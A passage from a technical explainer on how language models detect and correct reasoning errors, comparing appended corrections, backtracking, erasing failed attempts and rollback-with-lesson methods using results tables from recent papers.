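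Asking the model for its confidence may not help if the internal signal is unreliable. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* tests this on four ordinary models, which stated their confidence after each step of a math problem. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each failed solution. At that step, the models' average stated confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. When a right and a wrong step at the same position in a solution were compared, the wrong one had the lower stated confidence only 50% to 56% of the time, and chance is 50%.

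The same models did respond to doubt inserted from outside. Replacing the stated confidence at the wrong step with 10% led the models to correct themselves 4 to 23 percentage points more often than replacing it with 95%. Inserting the same low confidence after a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 23 points.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate an outside monitor would have to be. If doubt gains g points on wrong steps and loses h points on right ones, it helps on average only when the chance that a flagged step is wrong exceeds

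h / (g + h)

When the gain from revising a wrong step (g) equals the loss from revising a correct one (h), more than half the flagged steps must be wrong for revision to help overall. If the gain is 4 points and the loss is 23, more than about 85% must be wrong. In both cases, a monitor that flagged steps at random would do harm if most steps were correct.

### Checking the same answer again

Models trained to reason at length have nearly the opposite problem, because they often return to the same answer several times before stopping. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three such models, each with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and general knowledge. They marked every sentence in which a model arrived at an answer and could plausibly have stopped. The average attempt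 contained about eight such sentences, but 87% of attempts contained only one distinct answer.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the eight proposals to the attempts with a single answer, but the results table lists about six for those attempts and about eight for all attempts. By either count, the models repeatedly proposed the same answer. A word such as "Wait" or "But" followed at least half of the earlier proposals, compared with about 2% or less of the final ones.

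When an attempt contains only one distinct answer, its final answer is the same as its first. What the model wrote after its first answer could therefore have changed the result in at most about 13% of attempts, which is still enough to matter on a hard test. This count doesn't include mistakes that the model corrected before proposing any answer.

Cheng and colleagues then looked for an internal signal that makes a model stop or go on. After each proposal, they added a sentence asking for the model's confidence from 0 to 9, and compared its internal activity when the number was high and when it was low. The difference gave them a direction. Adding it to the model's activity made a backtracking word less likely, and subtracting it made one more likely. This direction worked about as well as one taken from actual examples of stopping and backtracking, although the stated confidence only weakly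 predicted when a model would stop.

Raising the confidence signal partway through an attempt shortened the rest by about 1,300 tokens and removed about four proposals. Lowering it added about 2,500 tokens and nearly five proposals. Accuracy changed little in either case, so most of these extra checks did little to raise the average score.

*Backtracking is Decorative*, a paper listed by the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, argues this more strongly. It finds that models decide to change course before they write the interrupting word. When the researchers removed the internal signal behind that decision, the models backtracked about half as often but answered correctly just as often. This held in several families of models, both in mathematics and in other subjects.

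The paper also traces the process in one model. One part acts as a sensor, another evaluates whether the reasoning is on a correct path, a gate combines their outputs, and a final part produces the word. All but the gate existed before reinforcement learning. By this account, training mainly taught the model when to use abilities it already had.

In the experiment, models lost half of their backtracking without losing accuracy, but the remaining half may include the corrections that matter. Accuracy may also have risen on some problems and fallen on others, leaving the average unchanged.

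### When correction does help

Planting an error in a model's reasoning tests whether the model can correct it. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. A separate model changed something in that opening, such as a decimal place or an operation, and the original model then continued as though it had written the altered text itself. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with and without the planted error.

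| Model | School mathematics, no error | School mathematics, planted error | Competition mathematics, no error | Competition mathematics, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
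| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |

R1, the largest of the seven models and one of two trained to reason at length, recovered almost completely from planted errors. The three smallest models mostly failed on school mathematics. Silver and colleagues describe self-correction as robust across models, which overstates the results of the small ones. But the two ordinary models with about 70 billion parameters solved more than 40% of the school problems after a planted error, without special training in correction.

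QwQ, the other reasoning model, depended heavily on the style of the opening. Its score on school mathematics fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when another model wrote the first 100 tokens, while R1 still scored 87.0% under the same conditions. QwQ usually checks its own work, but it often didn't start doing so after text in an unfamiliar style.

Planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones. In one example, the question gives an overtime rate of 1.2 times normal pay, and the altered solution uses 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B pointed out that the question gave 1.2 and corrected the rate. It could detect this error by comparing the solution with the question. Yang and Jia's results suggest that a model is more likely to accept an error it made itself.

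The stated-confidence experiment gives a rough idea of how often ordinary models recover from natural errors. Of its 2,017 solutions with a wrong step, 231 (about 11%) still reached the right answer. The small models recovered from planted errors at a similar rate, though the problems were different and some of the natural errors may have been harmless.

Planted-error tests rely on prefill, text that someone else places in the model's turn. Claude models from version 4.6 on reject prefill, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, so outside researchers can't run these tests on them.

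The value of correction also depends on the task. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) finds that backtracking hurts on factual questions and helps with counterfactual arithmetic, where the usual rules have changed. The models it tests tend to backtrack too much on the factual questions and too little on the arithmetic. Changing the first token from "Let" to "To" could alter the structure, length and accuracy of the reasoning that followed, which suggests that whether a model backtracks often has little to do with the problem.

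A model can also revise an answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* studies a model with 3.5 billion parameters that runs its internal state through the same layers 30 times before answering. After each pass, the researchers calculated which of four answers the model favoured. They counted a revision when one answer led for at least three passes and another then led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases.

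In one example, the model was asked to classify starfish. It first favoured "fish" and then switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm". The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and 52% of revisions ended on the right answer. Accuracy was 34% higher with a revision than without one. This must be a relative difference, so accuracy without a revision was about 39%.

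The comparison suggests that the useful part of a correction can be the extra computation, since this model never writes "Wait" or leaves a rejected answer in its context. It does not prove that revision caused the improvement, because the cases with and without revisions may differ in other ways.

### Erasing without undoing

PENCIL, the system built by Yang and colleagues, combines a chain of thought with deletion. The model marks where a piece of reasoning starts, where its result starts and where the result ends. As soon as it writes the last marker, the program applies this rule:

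C *(start marker)* T *(result marker)* A *(end marker)* → C A

C is the earlier context, T the reasoning and A the result. The program removes the reasoning and all three markers, and the model continues from C and A. In the multiplication example, the model might work through "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42" and keep only "102".

This removes the reasoning tokens but keeps the result A, whereas a rollback to C would discard both. The model then draws its next text from p(y | C, A) and can no longer read the reasoning that produced A. If that reasoning contained a mistake, the wrong result stays in the context without the steps that would reveal the mistake.

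The result is especially useful after a failed search. To solve a logical formula, the model sets one variable to true and works through what follows. If that leads to a contradiction, the program deletes the work but keeps the finding that this choice fails, and the model then tries false. A plain rollback would delete that finding too, so the model could choose true again.

PENCIL shortens the context by deleting finished reasoning. On formulas with ten variables, the longest context fell from 13,804 tokens to 2,507. On a harder type of formula, which must hold for both values of some variables, it fell from 151,661 to 649. The models had a limit of 2,048 tokens. At ten variables, PENCIL solved 100% of both types, while ordinary chain of thought solved 50% of the first and 73% of the second.

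On a logic puzzle about five houses and their owners, the scores were 97% and 25%. Guessing would have scored about 20%.

Most of this advantage comes from fitting within the limit. Yang and colleagues also removed the limit and trained both kinds of model on smaller versions of the harder formulas. Both could in principle solve the problems perfectly, but PENCIL learned them with less computation because each new token had less text to attend to.

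The theory explains why the gap grows. Suppose a computation takes T steps but needs only S units of memory at any time. An ordinary chain of thought records every step, so its context grows in proportion to T. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer with PENCIL's rule can do the same computation with a context proportional to S, though it still writes a total number of tokens proportional to T.

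The proof depends on when the model summarises. It does so only when the text is more than twice as long as the memory it needs to keep, so each summary is no longer than the reasoning it replaces, up to a constant factor. Rewriting the working memory after every step would also keep the context short, but the model would write about S tokens for each step.

PENCIL learned from solutions written by programs that carry out the correct search and mark what to delete. That works for puzzles with a known method. In open-ended reasoning, a model would have to judge for itself when a step is finished and which parts of it will matter later. Any detail it left out of the result would be lost.

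Anthropic's software does something similar with older Claude models, removing the thinking between turns and keeping the answer. In both cases, the model wrote the result while it could still read the reasoning. PENCIL recomputes the result's KV cache entries after deleting the reasoning, because the original entries could still carry information from the deleted tokens.

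## Does a failed attempt left in view help or harm?

The case for erasing a failed attempt rests on three claims: errors in the context lead to further errors, an error still affects a model's output after the model has identified it, and deleting the error restores performance. Experiments support each claim to some degree, but the effects vary widely between models and some tests have gaps. Erasing also has a drawback, because it removes the information that an approach failed.

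### Errors lead to more errors

In the running-total task, models did worse at turn 100 when more of the earlier totals were wrong. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model correctly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying a wrong total forward does not explain the drop. The earlier errors made the models worse at a step they could otherwise do.

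Their explanation is that a model trained to predict text learns to continue whatever patterns the text contains. Correct examples in a prompt make correct answers more likely, and a history full of mistakes seems to make them less likely.

Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when the program kept only the most recent turns in the context, and a smaller window worked better than a larger one. This method suits a running total, where only the latest total matters, but it would fail in tasks that depend on earlier details.

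Telling the models to recheck their earlier totals at every turn worked less well. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks used so many tokens that the models ran out of context sooner. Qwen3 models in thinking mode gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked models a question, inserted a wrong answer as though the model had given it, and asked the same question again without any sign that the answer was wrong. On 43 problems about shapes, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. Repeating the mistake lowered accuracy further. In three small open models, one inserted mistake lowered average accuracy on multiple-choice tests by 10% to 42%, depending on the model, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%.

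The models mostly copied the inserted answer. One test used graduate-level science questions with four options, and the inserted mistake was a random wrong option. If the mistake had no influence, about a third of a model's wrong answers would match it. After five repetitions, 65% to 94% of wrong answers matched it across seven open models.

Correct answers had a similar effect. After seeing a correct program five times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote identical programs in all 50 attempts on three of five coding problems. The effect is therefore partly a general tendency to repeat what is in the context, which does harm when the context is wrong.

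This is good evidence that unmarked errors are harmful, but weaker evidence against appended corrections, where the text says that the earlier answer was wrong. Repeating the same question and answer five times in a conversation also sets up a stronger pattern than a single failed attempt.

Training can reduce the effect. Nam and colleagues inserted wrong answers into training prompts and rewarded models for answering correctly anyway. After this training, Gemma 2 2B scored 33.8% on the science questions with three inserted mistakes in view. The same training without inserted mistakes left it at 4.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing. However, learning to ignore a wrong answer may not enable a model to find the right one, and the benefit did not reliably carry over to a series of the model's own attempts.

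### When the model knows the attempt is wrong

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each solution step by step, judge whether it was correct, and then solve the problem. The researchers chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. The table shows the percentage solved on ten problems from the AIME mathematics competition and 653 Game of 24 puzzles, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

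| Model | AIME 2024, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | Game of 24, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | – | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |
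| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 |

Cheng and colleagues summarise the losses as 10% to 20%, which fits the open models on mathematics, though some lost much more. Averaged over four sets of competition problems, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's score by about 3 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by about 2. Both models have since been superseded, and newer ones may be affected even less.

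A lower score alone does not show that an error still influences a model that has recognised it. The instructions allowed a model to adopt a draft it judged correct, so some models may have failed to spot the mistake. The task was also longer when the prompt included a draft.

Two further tests address the first problem. In one, the model was told in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warned not to copy its answer. Scores were still well below those without a draft, except on a benchmark that relies more on knowledge than on reasoning. In the other, Cheng and colleagues looked only at attempts in which the model had judged the draft incorrect. On these attempts, the two Nemotron models recovered most of the loss and in some cases did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B did not recover.

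| GPT-OSS-20B, percentage solved | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 51.9 | 51.9 | 40.2 | 58.6 |
| Wrong draft | 17.5 | 18.8 | 13.3 | 21.2 |
| Wrong draft that the model judged incorrect | 28.5 | 43.3 | 16.4 | 33.9 |
| Wrong draft, after extra training | 40.6 | 20.7 | 19.2 | 27.8 |

HMMT is another difficult mathematics competition. The third row leaves out every attempt in which the model missed the error, and a model probably misses errors more often on problems it finds hard. Leaving those attempts out should raise the scores, which may explain part of Nemotron's recovery. GPT-OSS-20B's poor scores are more convincing because they came despite this advantage.

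In the Game of 24, Cheng and colleagues found that a model's new attempts were closer to a wrong draft when the model could see it, even after a warning that it was wrong. They measured closeness by drawing each solution as a tree of operations and counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. The result suggests that a visible draft influences the structure of the next attempt, which can prevent the model from finding a correct answer. For the numbers 1, 5, 5 and 5, a wrong draft might be (5 − 1) × 5 + 5, which makes 25. A model that keeps 5 − 1 as its first step cannot reach 24, whatever it does with the other two fives. A correct solution is (5 − 1 ÷ 5) × 5, which starts by dividing 1 by 5.

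Thinking mode protected Qwen3 models in the running-total task but not in this one. One likely reason is that a model can do the next addition without looking at its old mistakes, and the thinking models rarely referred back to earlier answers. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, required the model to read the failed solution closely before writing its own.

GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually fell when it repeatedly revised its answer with the previous attempt in context. Taking the most common answer from separate attempts raised its accuracy.

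Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over after finding an error. When a draft was wrong, the training example paired a correct judgement that it was wrong with a solution the model had written without seeing the draft. When a draft was correct, the example taught the model to reuse its answer. As in the reset training used for unsafe text, the failed attempt stays in the context, but the model learns to write as if it were absent. The last row of the table shows a large improvement on one competition and small improvements on the others. Despite the examples of reuse, the model benefited less from correct drafts than it had before training.

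### Deleting a failed branch

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of deleting a failed attempt most directly, in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*. They took 240 chains of thought that had ended in a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, 80 by DeepSeek R1 and 160 by GPT-OSS-120B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked where each abandoned branch of reasoning began and ended. The original model then continued eight times from each of three versions of the text: one cut off just after the abandoned branch, one cut off just before it, and one with the branch replaced by a short summary.

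| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch replaced by a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Summarizing it instead produced more than 80% of that gain in three of the four rows, but only about 17% for GPT-OSS-120B's first failed branch.

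Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias the reasoning that follows. The choice of attempts makes this less certain, because they edited only those that had ended wrong. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem before it starts a branch that it will later abandon. Half of these branches lower the chance to 30%. The other half raise it to 70%, perhaps by ruling out a tempting mistake. On average they do no harm. But among attempts that end wrong, 70% contain a harmful branch and 30% a helpful one, so continuing from just after the branch succeeds

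0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 42%

of the time. Deleting the branch brings this back to 50%, an apparent gain of 8 points that comes entirely from the selection. The real effect may well be larger than this, but measuring it would require making the same edits to attempts that ended correctly.

Feng and colleagues also found that, in all ten models they studied, attempts with a smaller share of abandoned steps were more often right. Choosing the attempt with the smallest share from a set of 64 raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 5% to 13%. They describe this as evidence that abandoned steps cause wrong answers. But as with frequent revisions, a poor start could lead to both.

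### When only the present state should matter

In some searches, the next decision doesn't depend on the path taken so far. A Sudoku player, for example, needs only the half-filled grid and a list of the options already tried. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that the path still influences the decisions of transformers trained on full search histories, an effect the researchers call history entanglement.

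Phua and colleagues trained models with about 6 million parameters on records of a program solving logical formulas with 50 variables. At each step, a separate program worked out the consequences of the choices so far and wrote down the current state. The model then chose another value or went back. To test for entanglement, they collected 28,420 pairs of situations with the same state but different histories. An ordinary model preferred the same action in both situations in only 71% of the pairs.

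Their solution is a fixed rule that lets tokens in the current step attend to the problem and to that step, but not to any earlier step. With the right position numbering, the earlier steps then cannot affect the decision, and agreement rose to 100%. This has much the same effect as deleting the earlier steps, although they remain in the text.

| Model | Formulas solved with the history in the context | Formulas solved with the history deleted |
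|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, trained on full histories | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Restricted attention, trained on full histories | 28.9% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary attention, trained on 100,000 separate states | – | 93.0% |

The restricted model did poorly with the full history present because long histories pushed the current step to positions beyond those the model had seen in training. The ordinary model did even worse after the history was deleted because it had learned to rely on that history. Deletion worked here only for models that had learned in training to decide from the state alone. Randomly hiding parts of the history during training did not teach models to do this.

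These are small models trained for one kind of search, and the external program did much of the reasoning. Phua and colleagues suggest that large language models searching over their own reasoning may have the same weakness and that clearing the context could help, but they did not test this.

The state in these experiments also includes a list of alternatives already tried, so even where the path should not matter, the model still needs a record of what has failed.

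### The cost of forgetting

A plain rollback removes that knowledge. Suppose each attempt fails with probability p, and the program erases every failure before the next attempt. The chance of at least one failure is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, so the expected number of failures before a success is

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.5, this is one failure. Now suppose that failures stay in view and change the failure rate of every later attempt to q. The expected number becomes

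p + pq + pq² + … = p / (1 − q)

The expected number of failures is 0.625 if the visible failure helps and q falls to 0.2, but 1.67 if it misleads the model and q rises to 0.7. Keeping the failure in view reduces the expected number only when q is lower than p.

The scores from *Contextual Drag* give rough values for both rates. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B failed 48% of the time without a draft and 82.5% of the time with one wrong draft. That implies an average of 0.9 failures before a success if the program erases failed attempts and 2.7 if it keeps them. For GPT-5, both averages are about 0.13, so erasing makes little difference. These figures assume that all the problems are equally hard and that further failures leave q unchanged, although a second wrong draft made some models fail more often.

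Remembering a failed attempt helps most when the model is likely to repeat the same mistake. In the earlier example, where "48" is twice as probable as the correct "42", a model whose failures are erased produces an average of 2.3 wrong answers before "42". If the model never repeats a rejected answer and the remaining answers keep their relative probabilities, the average is 1.0.

A model could get this benefit without keeping the reasoning from the failed attempt. To avoid writing "48" again, it needs only a record that "48" was wrong.

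### Rolling back and keeping a lesson

One compromise is to delete the failed attempt but keep a short note about it when the model returns to the earlier point, much as the rollback with a self-criticism did for unsafe text. In 2026, two groups tested this with agents, which are models that work on longer tasks by using tools such as a command line.

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) save the agent's context and working files before each decision. A stuck agent can choose an earlier point, write down what it has learned, and resume from there with the old files restored. They tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After every failed submission, the agent received a description of the first requirement it had not met. A run ended in failure if five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement.

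| Version, using GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Rewinds context and files, keeps a lesson | 87.8% |
| Leaves the failed attempt in the context | 65.9% |
| Keeps no lesson | 51.2% |
| Does not restore the files | 43.9% |

Leaving the failed attempt in view lowered performance by 22 points, which supports erasing it. But in this test the lesson about what had gone wrong helped more than a clean context did. Dropping it lowered performance by 37 points, and the agent did worse than if it had never gone back.

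In one task, the agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images, then catalogue a folder without changing the six deliberately damaged files in it. The version that could not rewind ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files, and it could not recreate them exactly. Another version started over after each failure, with notes from earlier attempts. This restored the files but erased its repairs to the library each time, and it never completed the task in 26 restarts. The rewinding version made the same mistake, returned to the point just before it, and kept both its repairs and a note about the setting.

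The size of the gain probably depends on the tasks. Zhuang and colleagues designed this benchmark around related requirements and routine operations that are hard to undo, although every task can be solved without going back. On a separate set of command-line tasks, rewinding raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what the note should contain. Its system stores the goal, facts about the environment, the progress of earlier attempts, and the reason the latest one failed. It leaves out claims about the agent's current situation, because a rollback can make them false. Suppose an agent finds a key in a drawer, picks it up, and later rolls back to before it opened the drawer. A note that the key is in the drawer is still useful, but the agent no longer has the key.

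The same language model also acts as a reviewer that decides whether to roll back. If it does, the system looks for the latest saved point that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, to keep as much good work as possible. The agent can request a review but can't trigger a rollback itself.

A DeepSeek-V3 agent with no recovery method completed 67.9% of tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. Keeping lessons without rolling back raised the completion rate to 70.5%, and rolling back without keeping lessons raised it to 69.4%. Doing both raised it to 76.8%, a gain more than twice the sum of the two separate gains. A version that reviewed progress on a fixed schedule rolled back more often but completed only 69.0%.

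The method had the best success rate in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B answering research questions with tools, where a method that kept written reflections did slightly better (52.6% compared with 50.7%). Yu and colleagues suggest that the 24-step limit left too little time to benefit from going back.

These results seem to conflict with those of Feng and colleagues, who found that summarizing the failed branch helped less than removing it. The difference may be where the information comes from. In a mathematics problem, the model already has everything it needs, and a summary of a bad approach mainly directs attention back to it. The agent in the astronomy task discovered what the wrong setting did to the files by trying it, so deleting the attempt would have deleted that information too.

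Keeping useful parts of a failed solution can help in mathematics as well. Cheng and colleagues had models write a general strategy without seeing the failed draft, then use that strategy to filter out the draft's wrong or unhelpful steps. On HMMT 2025, Nemotron-32B solved 80.4% of the problems with no draft, 65.5% with the full wrong draft and 92.0% with the filtered draft. GPT-OSS-20B also did better with the filtered draft than with the full one, but it did best with no draft. Filtering at least doubled the computation, so it is not clear how much of Nemotron's gain came from the draft itself.

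The lesson an agent records from a failed attempt can also be wrong. If an agent tries a sound method with one bad setting and records that the method does not work, it may avoid the right solution from then on. Yu and colleagues therefore record the conditions under which an attempt failed, and treat a pattern as general only when several attempts support it. They still found cases where a mistaken diagnosis led the agent back to an approach that could not work.

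### Actions that cannot be undone

Deleting text from a model's context does not reverse the actions the model has taken. Zhuang and colleagues' system can restore files in the agent's working folder, but it cannot recall a sent email or undo other network requests or changes in outside services.

A rollback can then make the context inaccurate. An agent that returns to a point before it sent a payment has no record of the payment and may send it again. The version of AgentRewind that rolled back the context but not the files had a similar mismatch. It completed 43.9% of tasks, compared with 62.2% for the agent that never rolled back.

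When an action has permanent effects, a record of it has to survive the rollback, even if the reasoning behind it does not. AgentRewind relies on the agent to record such actions in its note. A program could instead copy every outside action into the restored context, so that a poor summary could not omit any.

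## Rollback and chain of thought at equal cost

Rollback and appended correction both use tokens on failed attempts, so if one scores higher, it may simply have used more computation. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of generated tokens (including those later deleted), the same number of verifier calls, the same amount of training data, and the same context length. None of the experiments below matches all four, but together they give some idea of when each method is worth the computation it uses.

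### The same tokens, two context lengths

Suppose a solution takes 1,000 tokens, and the model also makes five false starts of 200 tokens each. The model generates 2,000 tokens with either method. Rollback leaves 1,000 tokens in the context, while appended correction leaves all 2,000, plus a few for remarks such as "Wait, that is wrong".

The shorter context saves some computation, because each new token attends to fewer earlier ones. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, estimate the computation needed to write T tokens as

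L × [c × T + d × T(T + 1)/2]

L is the number of layers, d is the width of the model's internal activity, and c is the work per token that does not depend on the context. The last term counts pairs of tokens, since each token attends to itself and every token before it.

Appended correction involves about 2.0 million pairs. If the false starts are spread evenly through the solution, rollback involves about 1.1 million, with 0.5 million for the solution and 0.6 million for the false starts. That is 45% fewer pairs, but attention is a small part of the total computation at this length. Rollback would reduce the total by about 5% in the 38-million-parameter model that Qin and colleagues used for Sudoku, and by under 1% in a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. If the solution and the false starts were all 50 times longer, the reduction in the larger model would be about 22%.

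The difference in memory is larger, because rollback's KV cache ends up half the size of appended correction's. Rollback would also fit within a context limit of 1,500 tokens, while appended correction would reach the limit before it finished.

These savings are easy to lose. If seeing its failures helps the model avoid just one of the five false starts, it writes 1,800 tokens with appended correction and needs 6% to 9% less computation than with rollback in the two models above. Rollback also needs a trigger. A separate verifier as large as the writing model would roughly double the computation if it read every token once, although models read faster than they write. In a chain of thought, the model's checking is part of the text, so the token count already includes it. If the software discards the KV cache after each attempt, the model also has to reread the earlier text, which adds about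 2,500 tokens of reading in this example.

### Retrying on regret, or learning from marked mistakes

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) come closest to a direct comparison in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on school-style word problems generated by a program. A problem might state how many backpacks each of several classrooms has, often in terms of other quantities, and ask for one total. The arithmetic is simple, and the difficulty is in computing the quantities in a workable order. The training problems had up to 15 operations, and the hardest test problems in this series had 23.

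The model's most common mistake was starting on a quantity before working out everything that quantity depends on. Ye and colleagues trained a probe to detect this from the model's internal activity just after it had written the quantity's name. They call this internal signal "regret". The probe was 99% accurate over all possible quantities, but it detected only about 60% of the first mistakes in the model's own solutions.

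In the rollback version, a program checked each sentence with the probe. If the probe reported a mistake, the program deleted the sentence and had the model sample a new one, up to ten times per solution. This raised accuracy on the hardest problems from 78% to 80%.

The other version left the mistakes in the text. Ye and colleagues trained new models on solutions in which a sentence sometimes began with the wrong quantity, followed by a special marker and then the right one. They used the same number of training tokens as for the original model, so the training data contained fewer problems. At test time, the models generated text from left to right as usual, without a probe or deletion.

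| Training data and method | Hardest problems solved |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 77.7% |
| Correct solutions only, with rollback triggered by the probe | about 80% |
| 5% chance of a marked mistake before each step | 83.9% |
| 10% chance | 90.6% |
| 20% chance | 91.6% |
| 50% chance | 93.6% |

Leaving the wrong quantities out of the training loss raised the last figure to 94.8% but made little difference overall. The models did not learn to make many mistakes. With a 20% chance of a marked mistake in training, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

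Ye and colleagues argue that the gap exists because correcting an error is a different skill from detecting one. After a mistake, the model has to revise its internal calculations to find another step, whereas rollback relies on chance to produce a different one. To support this, they found that a light form of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters, could teach a model to detect errors but did little to help it correct them. Full fine-tuning worked when it used as much data as the original training.

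A weak detector makes chance less effective still. Suppose the model gets a step wrong with probability p on every draw, and the probe catches a share d of the wrong draws. If the program redraws until the probe raises no objection, the step ends up right with probability

(1 − p) / (1 − pd)

With d = 0.6, a step that the model gets right half the time ends up right 71% of the time. A step that it gets right only 10% of the time ends up right 22% of the time, because the model has many chances to make a mistake that the probe misses. With a perfect detector and unlimited draws, both steps would reach 100%. This fits the finding that a perfect detector improved results considerably, even though the probe was 99% accurate by the overall measure.

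The experiment is weaker evidence on whether to erase mistakes. The two models differed in their training as well as in what their contexts contained, and training on marked mistakes may have taught the second model to choose better steps. A cleaner test would take that model and delete each mistake from its context before it continued. The models also used the GPT-2 small architecture, which has only 12 layers, and the problems were synthetic and allowed essentially one kind of error.

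Ye and colleagues also tested training data that would be easier to produce because the marked mistakes did not have to be real. They took a quantity from later in a correct solution and marked it as a mistake, whether or not the model could already have computed it. With a 20% chance of inserting such a mistake before each step, accuracy on the hardest problems was 91.0%, almost the same as with real mistakes. With a 50% chance, it fell to 61.1%.

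### A backtrack token that starts a rollback

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, trained a model to request a rollback itself. They tested it on Countdown, a game of combining four numbers to reach a target. Half of the 500,000 training examples were correct solutions. Each of the others contained the start of a correct solution, followed by a wrong step and a backtrack token. The training loss excluded the wrong step, as in several of the methods for withdrawing unsafe text.

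To solve a problem, the program samples N continuations. It keeps those without the backtrack token as candidates. From those with the token, it selects about √N, deletes the last step of each, and samples again from there. It repeats this for b rounds, then returns the candidate with the highest average probability per token under the model. The table shows results for a model with one billion parameters on targets that did not appear in training.

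| Method | Samples (N) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, trained on correct solutions only | 1 | 28.9% |
| Best answer according to a separate reward model | 8 | 40.7% |
| Best answer according to a separate reward model | 32 | 27.0% |
| Self-backtracking, no rollback (b = 0) | 8 | 67.4% |
| Self-backtracking, no rollback (b = 0) | 32 | 72.1% |
| Self-backtracking, one round (b = 1) | 8 | 68.0% |
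| Self-backtracking, one round (b = 1) | 32 | 73.8% |

The paper reports a gain of more than 40 percentage points over greedy decoding. Almost all of that gain appears without any rollback (b = 0), and one round of rollback adds 0.6 to 1.7 points. The token seems to work mainly as a built-in verifier that identifies which samples to exclude.

Even that small gain may disappear at equal compute. With N = 8, the program selects about three failed attempts. Drawing eight new continuations for each brings the total to as many as 32 draws. Drawing 32 fresh samples without rollback solved 72.1% of the problems, compared with 68.0% with rollback. The comparison is approximate because a continuation from partway through a solution is shorter than a full attempt.

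Further rounds of rollback added little. Yang, Zhu and colleagues found that attempts after a second rollback were much less varied, a common problem when a program returns to the same prefix. A larger, three-billion-parameter model did worse than the small one, solving 62.0% at the best setting. In the version they published at the AAAI conference in 2026, this figure is 66.6%, still below the small model's 73.8%.

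The 2025 version also compares the method with two systems that write out their whole search, including failed attempts. Those systems solved 53.4% and 67.2% of problems with new targets. These figures come from the systems' own papers, so the comparison doesn't match the models or the amount of computation.

The search could also be used to train the model to answer without searching. After three rounds of training on its own correct solutions, the model did better with greedy decoding than it had with the search. Where this works, most of the computation for rollback happens during training, and each later answer needs only one attempt.

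### Written-out search or separate attempts

Qin and colleagues compared a model that writes out a search with one that makes many separate attempts, using equal amounts of computation. The search model keeps its failures in the context. Each separate attempt starts from the original question and cannot draw on earlier failures, so it has the same probabilities as an attempt made after rolling back to the beginning.

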